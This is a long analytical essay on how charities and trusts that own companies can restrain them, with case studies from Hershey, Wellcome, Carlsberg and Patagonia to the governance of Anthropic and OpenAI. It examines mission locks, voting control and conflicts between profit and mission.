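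A purpose trust, or any other arrangement that gives votes to people without a financial stake, has the same limitation. Those people may be free to restrain the company, but they also need a reason to do so. A duty to keep the company strong and independent is more likely to be a reason not to.

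## Can the parent end the conflict by selling its shares?

Bosch's charity kept the dividends and gave up the votes. A charity can also give up both by selling its shares and spreading the money across many other investments. It then loses nothing when its former company forgoes a profit, so s in the inequality H > v × s × C falls to zero. But the buyer now chooses the directors, so the charity can no longer restrain the company.

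Keeping the shares preserves the votes but leaves the charity exposed to one company. Klick and Sitkoff (2008) explain the danger in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* by imagining ten companies in different industries, all with the same expected return. If the companies' returns are unrelated, a charity that divides its money equally among them has the same expected return as if it owned only one, with a tenth of the variance. If one company's value typically moves by 30% in a year, the value of the ten together moves by about 9.5%. Real companies partly rise and fall together, so diversifying reduces risk by less than this, but it costs almost nothing. Trustees are therefore normally expected to diversify under American trust law.

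Some parents can avoid part of this dilemma by selling equity while keeping control. A parent with high-vote shares can sell its other shares, and the OpenAI Foundation has special shares that preserve its control. Without such an arrangement, a sale large enough to end the parent's dependence usually ends its control too. In 2002, the charitable trust behind the Hershey chocolate company was ready to give up control, but the state of Pennsylvania objected.

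### Why the Hershey trust wanted to sell

Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine founded a school for orphan boys in Pennsylvania in 1909. In 1918, he gave the school's trust nearly everything he owned, including control of his chocolate company. The American limit on foundations' business holdings does not apply to this trust because tax law treats it as a "supporting organization". Congress seems to have created the exemption partly for Hershey's benefit.

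In 2002 the trust held 32% of the company's shares and 77% of the votes. The shares made up 57% of the trust's $5.8 billion in assets and produced 40% of its investment income. The same 17 people ran the trust and the school, which had about 1,300 pupils.

*Hershey School Part of Fight Over Candy Giant* (Zehr, 2002) reports that the trustees justified selling by telling the press they had a duty "to diversify and protect the assets of the trust". The collapse of Enron and WorldCom had just shown how quickly a large company could fail. In December 2001, the state attorney general's office had also reportedly urged the trustees to diversify.

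The trustees could have sold only part of their stake and kept control. Hershey's high-vote shares carry ten votes each. If the trust had kept 16% of the company, half its stake, entirely in those shares, it would still have had about 66% of the votes, and Hershey stock would have fallen to about 29% of the trust's assets. The trustees had considered and rejected having the company buy back some of their shares. The trust could collect the premium that buyers pay for control only by giving up control.

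### Eight weeks in 2002

The Wall Street Journal reported the planned sale on 25 July, and Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 that day. The company's chief executive had tears in his eyes when he told employees, and he publicly disagreed with the trust. Residents put up signs reading "Don't Shut Down Chocolate Town". The school's alumni association and six former trustees also opposed the sale.

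So did Mike Fisher, the attorney general, who was running for governor that November. On 12 August he asked the Orphans' Court, which supervises trusts, to make any sale conditional on its approval. On 23 August he asked it to stop the trustees from agreeing to a sale in the meantime.

At the hearing on 3 September, former Hershey chief executive Richard Zimmerman predicted that a buyer would cut jobs and close plants, probably starting with the old factory in Hershey. The trustees' investment adviser testified that their portfolio was twice as risky as a typical college's, but admitted the school had never been short of money. Judge Warren Morgan granted the injunction the next day.

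Morgan gave his reasons in an opinion attached to the appeal ruling, *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (Colins, 2002). He held that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, so the attorney general may ask whether a sale would harm the public even if the trust deed allows it. An injunction would only delay a sale, which could not be undone once completed. Pennsylvania did not require trusts created before 1999 to diversify. Morgan also saw no explanation of why the trustees could not sell some shares and keep control. The trust had told him in 1999 that its accumulated income of $750 million was more than the school would ever need.

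The appeal court upheld the injunction by four votes to one. It called the attorney general's authority an important question but left it undecided, considering only whether Morgan had "apparently reasonable grounds". Judge Pellegrini, dissenting, argued that the attorney general's power over charities must be tied to the founder's wishes, and that the Hersheys' deed left investment decisions to the trustees. In his view, Fisher could challenge a finished agreement but could not act as a co-trustee while the trustees were still negotiating. The injunction barred even an "understanding" with a buyer, so the trustees could not work out a deal for the court to examine.

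The trustees abandoned the sale on 17 September, the day before the appeal court ruled. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley had bid $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury had jointly offered about $10.5 billion. The trustees' chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. The trustees met for ten hours and, shortly before midnight, voted ten to seven to reject every bid. The next day the shares fell from $73.81 to $65.00.

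Morgan lifted the injunction in October but ordered the trust to give the attorney general prompt written notice of any future plan to sell control. He called the trustees "distant and disconnected from the charitable interests they serve", according to Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*. In November ten trustees left the board, including the seven who had voted to continue the sale. Fisher lost his election, despite television advertisements claiming he had saved more than 6,000 Hershey jobs.

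A new state law made a later sale even harder. Trustees in Hershey's position must consider how their investment decisions affect the local community, and must tell the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees before selling control. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale is necessary to keep the company viable and to protect the trust's assets or purpose. A trust that only wants to reduce its risk would struggle to prove that.

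### What the cancelled sale cost

Klick and Sitkoff used an event study to estimate the cost. This method compares a share's actual return on the day of some news with the return it would probably have had without it. They looked at the 100 trading days before the announcement to see how Hershey's shares usually moved with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies:

expected return = λ + φ × market return

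Here λ is a constant and φ measures how strongly Hershey's shares respond to the market. The actual return minus the expected return is the "abnormal" return, which is attributed to the news.

| Date in 2002 | News | Actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Plan to sell becomes public | +25.3% | −0.2% | +25.5% |
| 4 September | Judge grants the injunction | −4.1% | +0.6% | −4.7% |
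| 18 September | Trustees abandon the sale | −11.9% | −0.2% | −11.8% |

The July jump was about 21 times the size of an ordinary day's unexplained movement, so it can't plausibly be chance. Some of Hershey's competitors also rose that day, and controlling for them reduces the estimate to 22.6%. The injunction's effect is less certain. When Klick and Sitkoff compared it with Hershey's returns on 600 randomly chosen days, it was no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

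They conclude that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, of which the trust lost about $850 million. These figures look too high because they come from applying the 25.5% rise to the company's value after the jump, $10.7 billion, instead of its value before, about $8.5 billion. On the lower base, the gain was about $2.2 billion and the trust's 32% share of it was about $700 million, which is still a lot of money for a school.

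The number is harder to interpret. Klick and Sitkoff take it as a sign that the trustees had supervised the company badly, since good supervisors with 77% of the votes should already have made it worth more. But a bidding contest can also raise the price of a well-run company, because a competitor may save money by combining the two businesses or may simply overpay. Klick and Sitkoff acknowledge this, and reply that the trust missed the money either way. They are right about the school, which could have spent the money whatever the buyer's reason for paying it. But the reason matters a lot for society as a whole, because overpayment moves wealth from one set of shareholders to another without creating any.

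Some of the premium might also have come at the expense of the town's workers, if a buyer planned to save money by closing the Hershey factory. Klick and Sitkoff calculate that each of the company's 13,700 employees would have had to value blocking the sale at more than $199,000 to outweigh what shareholders lost. On the lower estimate, the figure is about $160,000. Few factory jobs are worth that much more than the next best job, but a town can lose more than wages. A local official told Florida Trend, "If Hershey goes away, we lose that identity."

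### The founder, the town and the orphans

The trust's opponents said Milton Hershey would have wanted it to protect the town. He kept control of the company until he died in 1945, and he built the town's houses, bank, theatre and hospital. He set up separate trusts for the residents' education and the local public schools, and left local people in charge of everything. Morgan called the connection between company, school and community "symbiotic", and a former board member told Zehr that Hershey had planned them as "all woven together".

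Hershey's deed gives this argument less support. It names the school as the only purpose for the trust's income, and it does not require the trustees to keep the company. Its preference for orphans from three nearby counties only determines which children the school admits first. Hershey himself considered selling the company more than once, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey’s Trust*. His separate trusts for the town can support either side, because they show both that he cared about the residents and that he knew how to provide for them in a deed when he wanted to.

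Morgan's point about money was stronger. In the inequality, his claim was that v was close to zero, because another dollar would have done little for a school with hundreds of millions unspent. If so, the trust could easily forgo the premium. But v was low mainly because the trustees were not using the money they had. The school had no more pupils in 2005 than in 1963. Morgan himself had refused to let the trust spend its surplus on a research institute because, he said, the Hersheys wanted to care for as many children as the income would permit. If that was what they wanted, $700 million could have paid for the care of many more children.

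Most published legal commentary sides with the trustees. Komoroski's *The Hershey Trust's quest to diversify* argues that an attorney general's power should be limited when trustees diversify in good faith under a deed that lets them choose investments. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Dangerous Precedent for Donors* (2002), an opinion article by a lawyer for nonprofits, warns that people will give less if politicians can redirect their gifts to the local economy.

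The case also complicates the test of enforcement, because an official who is strong enough to hold a parent to its mission can also make it serve other interests. Fisher obtained an injunction 23 days after his first petition, which is very fast given that officials like him often have almost no staff for charities. However, he was enforcing the interests of the town, where many residents could vote for him, unlike orphans from elsewhere.

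### The trust since 2002

Keeping control did not protect the jobs for long. In 2007 Hershey announced that it would close a third of its production lines, cut 1,500 jobs, or 12% of its workforce, and open a factory in Mexico. The trust did not prevent the cuts. Later that year the trust forced out most of the company's directors, complaining that the share price had grown half as fast as the market. It intervened over profits, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did in 2025, and it again promised to keep control.

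Wrigley might not have protected the factories any better. It promised to keep them open, but its later owner would have had to honor that promise, and Wrigley sold itself to Mars, Hershey's biggest competitor, in 2008.

In 2016 the trust rejected a $23 billion offer from Mondelez, the maker of Oreo biscuits. The trust was by then worth $12 billion and held more than two-thirds of its investments in Hershey, according to Fortune's *Hershey Trust Reaches In-Principle Reform Agreement* (2016). This made it even less diversified than in 2002. Its assets had more than doubled while it paid for the school, but that was lucky and does not show that the risk was worth taking. Sitkoff told reporters that the trust was exposing money for needy children to "needless risk".

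The trust had governance problems of its own that summer. Several trustees had resigned, and the attorney general's office had threatened to have others removed. A settlement set ten-year term limits and capped trustees' pay. Three trustees sat on Hershey's board, although the trustees had agreed in 2002 to end such overlap. The attorney general, Kathleen Kane, had lost her law licence, and an alumnus told Fortune that the office was too dysfunctional to fix the trust.

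Mondelez approached Hershey again in December 2024, and the trust reportedly turned it down because the price was too low. In 2025 the trust still had nearly 80% of the votes, though it owned a little over a quarter of the shares.

### Two charities that sold

Federal tax rules and a Delaware court pushed another American charity, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, towards a sale. Hughes, an aviator and film producer, created the institute in 1953 and gave it his defence company, Hughes Aircraft, as its only asset. He was the institute's sole trustee, so he alone controlled the company, and it could keep its profits for research and development instead of paying dividends. The institute spent less than $5 million on its charitable work in its first ten years.

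Hughes died in 1976, and in 1984 a Delaware court ordered the appointment of new trustees. After that, a full or partial sale seemed almost inevitable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hughes Aircraft Put Up for Sale*. Tax rules required medical research institutes to spend at least 3.5% of their assets each year, according to Time's *Hughes for Sale*. On a company worth $5.2 billion, that came to $182 million a year, far more than the institute was used to spending.

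In June 1985 the trustees deliberated for nine hours and chose General Motors' offer of about $5.2 billion over bids from Ford and Boeing (Los Angeles Times' *GM to Purchase Hughes Aircraft* (1985)). The institute ran a $3 million research programme in 1975. Within a few years of the sale it was giving about $200 million a year to biomedical research and expected to reach $300 million by 1990, according to The Scientist's *Donald Fredrickson*. The new trustees and the tax rule would have forced spending up even without the sale, but the trustees could hardly have found so much money while the company kept its profits.

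For a time after the sale, the institute still depended partly on Hughes's performance. It received $2.7 billion in cash and the rest, almost half the proceeds, in special General Motors shares with dividends tied to Hughes's earnings. By 1988 the institute was negotiating to change the terms because it needed "additional income and liquidity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM May Restructure Price Deal on H Stock* (1988). A charity that accepts a buyer's shares as payment can still bear the financial risk of owning the company after giving up control of it.

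In Britain, the Wellcome Trust sold Wellcome, the maker of AZT, in stages. It floated the company in 1986, and a further sale of shares in 1992 raised over £2 billion and left it with about 40%. In January 1995 Glaxo, a larger drug company, offered about £9 billion for all of Wellcome, after securing the trust's promise to accept unless somebody bid more. Wellcome's board wanted the company to stay independent and looked for another bidder, but found none and gave in within two months.

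The trust spent tens of millions of pounds a year on research in the mid-1980s and several hundred million by the end of the 1990s, when a laboratory it had helped to set up near Cambridge was sequencing about a third of the human genome. Part of the increase came from Wellcome's rising share price and the stock-market boom of the 1990s. But committing so much to long projects would have been imprudent if the trust had still relied on one drug company's dividends.

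### What the buyers did next

Glaxo closed Wellcome's main British research laboratories, at Beckenham, and cut thousands of jobs. The trust had no vote on these decisions. General Motors later disposed of Hughes's defence business in a $9.8 billion deal with Raytheon, another weapons maker, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *GM Completes Spinoff, Sale of Hughes Unit*. The medical charity that had sold Hughes twelve years earlier might have had views on who should take over the business, but it no longer had a say.

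Neither charity seems to have given up much restraint over its company by selling. Howard Hughes had not used his position to make an arms company serve medicine, and Wellcome's trustees had let others set the price of AZT. Both charities existed to fund research, which they could do as well with Treasury bonds as with shares in a drug company. The Hershey trust's written mission is similar, since a school needs income but does not need to own a chocolate company. For charities like these, selling is the sensible way to end the conflict, but Pennsylvania blocked the Hershey sale to protect a town that the trust's deed did not name as a beneficiary.

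The answer is different if the parent's mission concerns what the company itself does. Suppose such a parent owns 25% of a company worth $100 billion and sells its stake for $25 billion. The sale reduces its financial risk but doesn't make it richer. Suppose the company then develops a product that would earn $4 billion and do $5 billion of harm. Had the parent kept its stake, it would have given up its $1 billion share of the profit to stop the product, assuming it valued preventing a dollar of harm as highly as making a dollar of grants. A new owner who cares only about profit will launch the product, and the former parent can only spend some of its $25 billion repairing the damage. How much the mission loses from the sale depends on whether the parent would have used its votes to stop such products.

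## Which mission locks hold when money is at stake?

A charity that keeps its company may worry that its future directors will abandon the mission for money. Founders have the same worry about their successors. Both can try to prevent this with a mission lock, a legal or contractual device meant to bind later owners or directors to the mission.

A mission lock is weak if the people who can remove it would get richer by doing so and could do it without outsiders noticing in time to object. It is much stronger if they need the consent of someone who gains nothing from its removal.

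Most mission locks fix who owns a company or what its charter says. Such a lock could keep a company independent without ever stopping it from selling something harmful. Restraining a company requires someone who can stop a particular act, such as a product launch, and few locks give anyone that power.

### Carlsberg lowers its minimum

Until 2007, the Carlsberg Foundation's charter required it to own at least 51% of the brewer's capital. This made growth expensive, because whenever Carlsberg sold new shares, the foundation had to buy about half of them to stay above the minimum. Thomsen considers limited access to new equity the most important weakness of foundation ownership.

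In 2007 the Carlsberg Foundation lowered its minimum stake in Carlsberg to 25% of the capital, as long as it kept at least 51% of the votes. The public authorities approved the change, which a Danish foundation cannot make alone. The next year Carlsberg and the Dutch brewer Heineken bought a British competitor, Scottish & Newcastle, for £7.8 billion, and Carlsberg raised about 30 billion kroner by selling new shares. Under the old clause, the foundation would have had to buy roughly 15 billion kroner of those shares. Instead its stake fell from about 51% to 30%, and it kept roughly three-quarters of the votes.

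The foundation stood to gain from the change because it depends on Carlsberg's dividends, but the officials who approved it did not, and the change was public. This was a fairly good lock, yet it didn't hold when the company wanted to expand. The change may have been reasonable, because a larger brewery arguably served the founder's purpose too. But the expansion also brought risks. It gave Carlsberg sole control of Baltika, Russia's largest brewer, until the Russian state took over Baltika's management in 2023. Carlsberg sold it the following year.

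The foundation gave up the minimum that was expensive to keep and retained the one that preserved its control. The effect on restraint is mixed. If the foundation made Carlsberg forgo 100 million kroner of profit, it would now bear about 30 million of the loss instead of 51 million. But neither version of the clause concerns what Carlsberg sells, so the foundation could comply with either and never restrain the company.

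### Vetoes for an outsider

Some companies give an outside body a "golden share", which carries a veto over certain changes but usually no right to profits. Golden shares are common in steward-ownership, where people who run the company hold nearly all the votes but cannot sell them for personal gain. In these companies, the outside body can block a sale of the company or a change to the rules on votes and profits.

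In 2018, the owners of Ecosia, a German search engine that spends its profits on planting trees and other climate projects, gave up the right to sell the company or take profits out of it. The owners, Christian Kroll and Tim Schumacher, gave the Purpose Foundation a share that lets it veto a sale. The foundation, which holds similar shares in other companies, would earn nothing if Ecosia were sold.

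The foundation's veto over a sale of Ecosia is about as strong as a lock on ownership gets, but there is no public record of the foundation using it. Perhaps nobody has proposed a sale because they know the foundation would block it, or perhaps nobody has offered enough money to test the veto.

The news agency Reuters did receive such an offer. When it went public in 1984, it issued a Founders Share to a separate company, whose trustees were to protect the agency's independence and freedom from bias. The trustees could outvote all the other shareholders to defend certain rules, including one that stopped anyone from owning 15% or more of Reuters.

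In 2007 the Canadian publisher Thomson offered about £8.7 billion for Reuters. The Thomson family's holding company would own about 53% of the combined business. Reuters's trustees waived the ownership limit for the family, on terms that extended the agency's principles and the Founders Share to the new company.

The Founders Share paid no dividend, so the trustees' position gave them no financial reason to agree. They may well have believed that a bigger company could better afford good journalism, as Carlsberg's owner believed that a bigger brewery would serve its mission. A veto holder with nothing to gain can accept that argument in good faith, and sometimes it will be right. The trustees at least got something in return, which they could not have done without a veto.

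Neither veto was designed to control the companies' everyday conduct. The Purpose Foundation could not use its golden share to stop Ecosia from filling its search results with misleading advertisements, as long as the owners did not take the money for themselves.

### Patagonia's two new owners

A purpose trust can give more control than a golden share because it can hold all of a company's votes. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that trustees manage a purpose trust to achieve a purpose, whereas most trusts exist to benefit particular people.

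In September 2022, Yvon Chouinard's family gave away Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company he founded, then worth about $3 billion. The voting shares, 2% of the total, went to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98% went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that fights climate change and protects land. Patagonia pays Holdfast the profit it does not reinvest, which the company expected to be about $100 million a year.

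Bosch also separates votes from dividends, but its voters' role is to protect the company's independence. Patagonia's trust protects the company's environmental purpose as well. The trust has no economic stake, so s is zero in the inequality H > v × s × C. It also has a reason to care about H when the harm is to nature, which Bosch's voters seem to lack.

The separation still leaves the trustees a reason to favor profit, though. Suppose Patagonia could earn another $10 million a year by switching to a dirtier fabric. The trust would receive none of it, but Holdfast could use it to buy forests, and the trustees presumably care about forests. They could justify the dirtier fabric by the good the money would do, as a director of any grant-making parent could.

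The trust is also hard to supervise from outside. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue, so enforcement depends largely on whoever the founders chose to enforce it. The Chouinard family has kept a guiding role in the trust. Holdfast has the strongest financial reason to monitor Patagonia, but it has no votes and would be more likely to object to lost profit than to a polluting fabric.

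There is no public case of Patagonia's trust blocking anything profitable. The company switched to organic cotton in 1996, when ordinary cotton was cheaper, but its founder, Yvon Chouinard, made that decision while he still owned the company. We will know more about the trust once people who never worked with Chouinard are running it and the company has had a few bad years.

### A trust that appoints Anthropic's directors

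Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no claim on profits and no vote on general shareholder matters, but it elects most of the company's board. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the week the company went public, describes the trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees".

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a special share with 50.1% of that vote, so the founders can normally choose all three.

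The trust cannot freely fill one of its four board seats. When it appoints someone to this "designated" seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the company's president, sits on that committee. If the trust's other three directors disagreed with the three chosen by the founders, the designated director would have the deciding vote, so the trust's majority may depend on this seat.

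The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. One of its four board seats was vacant in October 2026, leaving three directors on each side. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the chief executive could break a tie under the charter then in force.

The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four who were serving in October: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. A fifth position was vacant. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The difference matters if trustees have to judge a technical warning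 that the company's managers dispute.

Anthropic's trustees cannot stop a product themselves. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that, according to the company's filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) therefore seems to overstate the trust's power when it describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. The trustees can advise the directors and replace them if they ignore the advice. That might work in a long disagreement about the company's direction, but a dangerous product could be launched before new directors had time to review it.

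The 2023 charter gave the trustees advance notice of certain key board actions, which would help if a model release counted as one. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found no clear answer in the prospectus about who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. By contrast, OpenAI's safety committee has explicit authority to halt a release.

Changing the powers of Anthropic's trust is difficult but possible. Before the listing, converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required its own consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholder, according to loops. The original design also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Stokel-Walker reports that changes under the new structure need substantial agreement from several parties.

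The employees, one of these groups, have a special class of shares that votes only on certain matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes their votes as a planned tie-breaker. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

If he is right, the people who can overrule the trust have a lot of money at stake. Their special shares pay nothing, but each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $21 billion at the 20 November closing price of $88.91. A decision that cut the share price by 4% would cost each of them about $850 million. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce the personal loss to about $170 million. But they would each have about $680 million less to give away, so they would still have a reason to hesitate. Many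 employees own ordinary shares too.

The trust may become more powerful as the founders leave. Their special share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them left for 90 days, but the trust's share has no expiry date, according to Lichtenberg. As a listed company, Anthropic has to disclose amendments to its charter, which makes a quiet change harder. But ordinary shareholders could do little about an amendment while the founders held 50.1% of the general vote.

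The trust's directors still have to worry about money, even though they have no economic stake. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. The company kept about $117 billion from its share sales, which would cover that first year. The directors could therefore afford to delay a model by some months, but stopping the company's main products for several years would be much harder to afford.

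### The ice cream board

Some mission locks are meant to restrict a company's conduct directly. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement set up an independent board with primary responsibility for the brand's social mission. Unilever could not simply dismiss this board, but it kept responsibility for finance and operations.

In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories because sales there were inconsistent with its values. Some American states responded by selling their investments in its parent, Unilever. In June 2022, Unilever sold the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel to its local licensee, who could keep selling the ice cream in the territories. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued, saying Unilever had needed its consent. That August, a federal judge refused to issue an emergency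 order because the board had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. The two sides settled in December, leaving the sale in place.

People disagree strongly about whether the ice cream should have stayed on sale, but the lock was weak either way. The board considered the sales a matter of mission, Unilever considered them a matter of operations, and each could cite the agreement. Unilever could then sell the part of the business in dispute. The board objected quickly, but this did not help much without a court order.

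A lock on conduct would be more reliable if it named the acts it covered and bound anyone who bought the relevant business. Lundbeck did something like this when it sold Nembutal to a buyer that agreed to keep the drug from being used in executions.

### What a public benefit charter requires

A public benefit charter gives a company's directors a duty that few people can enforce, whereas the board of Ben & Jerry's at least had a contract to rely on.

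In Delaware, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law sets no weights for these interests. Directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest meet the duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve their decision.

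Suppose the directors of such a company learn that a product would earn $1 billion and do $2 billion of harm to outsiders. If they blocked it, shareholders who sued over the lost profit would probably fail. But if they released it after carefully discussing its benefits, a suit over the harm would probably fail too. The charter makes restraint legally safer for directors who already want it, but gives other directors little incentive to choose it.

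Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the company. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less. For Anthropic, 2% would cost about $30 billion, but about 22,500 shares would meet the lower threshold, so a small investment fund could bring a case. People who own no shares cannot sue over this duty, even if the product harms them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the public benefit form lets directors balance interests but leaves them directly accountable only to shareholders, which is partly why the company created its trust.

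Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations since 2013, but there is no well-known case of a Delaware court making one give up profit for its public benefit. Outsiders may not have enough information to bring such a case. Many states require benefit corporations, a similar form, to publish a report on their public benefit. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray, 2015) found that fewer than one in ten of the companies it checked had complied. Delaware requires only a statement to shareholders every two years, which the company does not have to publish.

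Shareholders can also remove the duty by voting to give up public benefit status. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote for this, but since 2020 the default has been an ordinary majority, and the board must propose the change first. At Anthropic, the founders could usually supply that majority, but directors elected by the trust could protect the charter by refusing to propose the change.

A private company can drop its benefit corporation status without much publicity. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was a benefit corporation in Nevada but had given up the status by May 2024. This became widely known only in August 2025, when it was too late for anybody to object.

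### The locks compared

| Device | Who can undo it | Do they gain? | Would outsiders notice in time? | Can it stop a harmful product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum stake (Carlsberg) | The foundation, with official approval | The foundation may; the officials do not | Yes, officials have to approve | No |
| Golden share (Ecosia) | The owners, with the outside foundation's consent | The owners may; the outside foundation does not | Yes, the foundation has to agree | No |
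| Purpose trust (Patagonia) | Mainly the people in charge of the trust | Not personally, though Holdfast would have more to spend | Perhaps not | Only through the directors it elects |
| Trust that appoints directors (Anthropic) | Several parties, perhaps the founders and employees together | Founders and many employees would | Probably, but ordinary shareholders could not outvote the founders | Only through the directors it elects |
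| Independent mission board (Ben & Jerry's) | The owner can sell the business in dispute | Yes | Yes, but the court did not stop the sale | In principle, but it failed in 2022 |
| Public benefit charter | The board and a majority of the votes | Shareholders may | Usually in a listed company; perhaps not in a private one | No, but it protects directors who choose to |

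## What control did OpenAI's nonprofit keep in 2025, and what did it give up?

Since October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has held special shares that let it choose the directors of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that makes ChatGPT. It can also veto changes to the company's mission, and one of its committees can halt the release of an AI model, a power that few parents have in writing. But the foundation also owns about a quarter of the company, so it would lose money by using these powers against a profitable product. Before October 2025, the nonprofit had broader control, but when its board used that control to dismiss the chief executive in 2023, it had to take him back within five days.

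### A company with capped returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. Donations could not pay for the computing power this required, so in 2019 the nonprofit created a subsidiary that could raise money from investors and give employees a share of the profits.

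The subsidiary capped investors' returns. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes a limit of 100 times the original investment, with everything above it going to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI never published the caps that applied to all its later investors.

Because investors' returns were capped, the nonprofit's share of profit would have been largest if OpenAI built the very powerful AI that the nonprofit existed to control. The nonprofit's ordinary stake was reportedly only about 2% in 2023, so it had little to lose by blocking a moderately profitable product. But once investors had reached their caps, it would have received nearly all further profit.

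The nonprofit's other rights partly offset this. The company's commercial interests ranked below the mission, and Microsoft, its largest investor, had no rights to any AGI OpenAI built. The nonprofit could therefore have kept OpenAI's AGI off the market.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no details. Nobody seriously disputed their legal power to do this.

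Microsoft had no vote, but it offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of campaigners that includes a former OpenAI employee, cites a Reuters report that investors considered suing the board. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

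The board backed down mainly because the company could not operate without its staff, not because of the nonprofit's own wealth. The nonprofit had a small stake, and only one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had a financial interest in the company. He changed sides within days. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it, so the staff could have continued the same work there. In the inequality H > v × s × C, *s* was small, but the threatened walkout also reduced H, the harm that the board could hope to prevent.

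The episode is limited evidence about restraint because a law firm's review later found that the board dismissed Altman over a loss of trust, not over product safety or the pace of development. Employees might have supported a board that pointed to a specific danger, and they might accept a delayed product more readily than the loss of a popular chief executive. The board also did not give in completely, since Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024. But the dismissal showed that a parent with full legal authority to act can still fail if the staff would rather leave than accept its decision.

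### A plan to end the nonprofit's control

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the whole business. The nonprofit would have kept some shares and pursued charitable projects in health care, education and science. It would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder.

Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings had begun reviewing OpenAI's plans that October, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta was also investigating. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. OpenAI (2025) attributed the change to talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. As at Hershey, the officials could step in because they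 had a proposed transaction to review.

OpenAI still meant to remove the profit caps. Altman told employees that they had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Competition makes enormous profits less likely, but some investors cared a good deal about the caps, which would hardly have mattered to them if they had thought such profits very unlikely. SoftBank, for example, could reduce its planned investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

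OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he had secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, and a commitment from OpenAI to stay in California. Keeping OpenAI in California does little for humanity as a whole. As in Pennsylvania, the attorney general represented the charity's beneficiaries but also looked after his state.

### The powers that remain

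The foundation's control comes from its Class N shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), these shares give the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The foundation keeps these rights as long as it holds the shares, and only its own board can decide to give them up.

Only the foundation can appoint directors, but it shares the power to remove them. Not For Private Gain points out that shareholders can also do so by a two-thirds vote, though those other than the foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share voted and the foundation used its 26% to protect a director, about 90% of the other shares would have to vote for removal. The foundation would then choose the replacement, so shareholders could harass a board they disliked but would struggle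 to take it over.

The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, to sell itself or its main assets, or to create new shares with voting rights over directors. These vetoes protect the foundation's control but would not stop a dangerous product.

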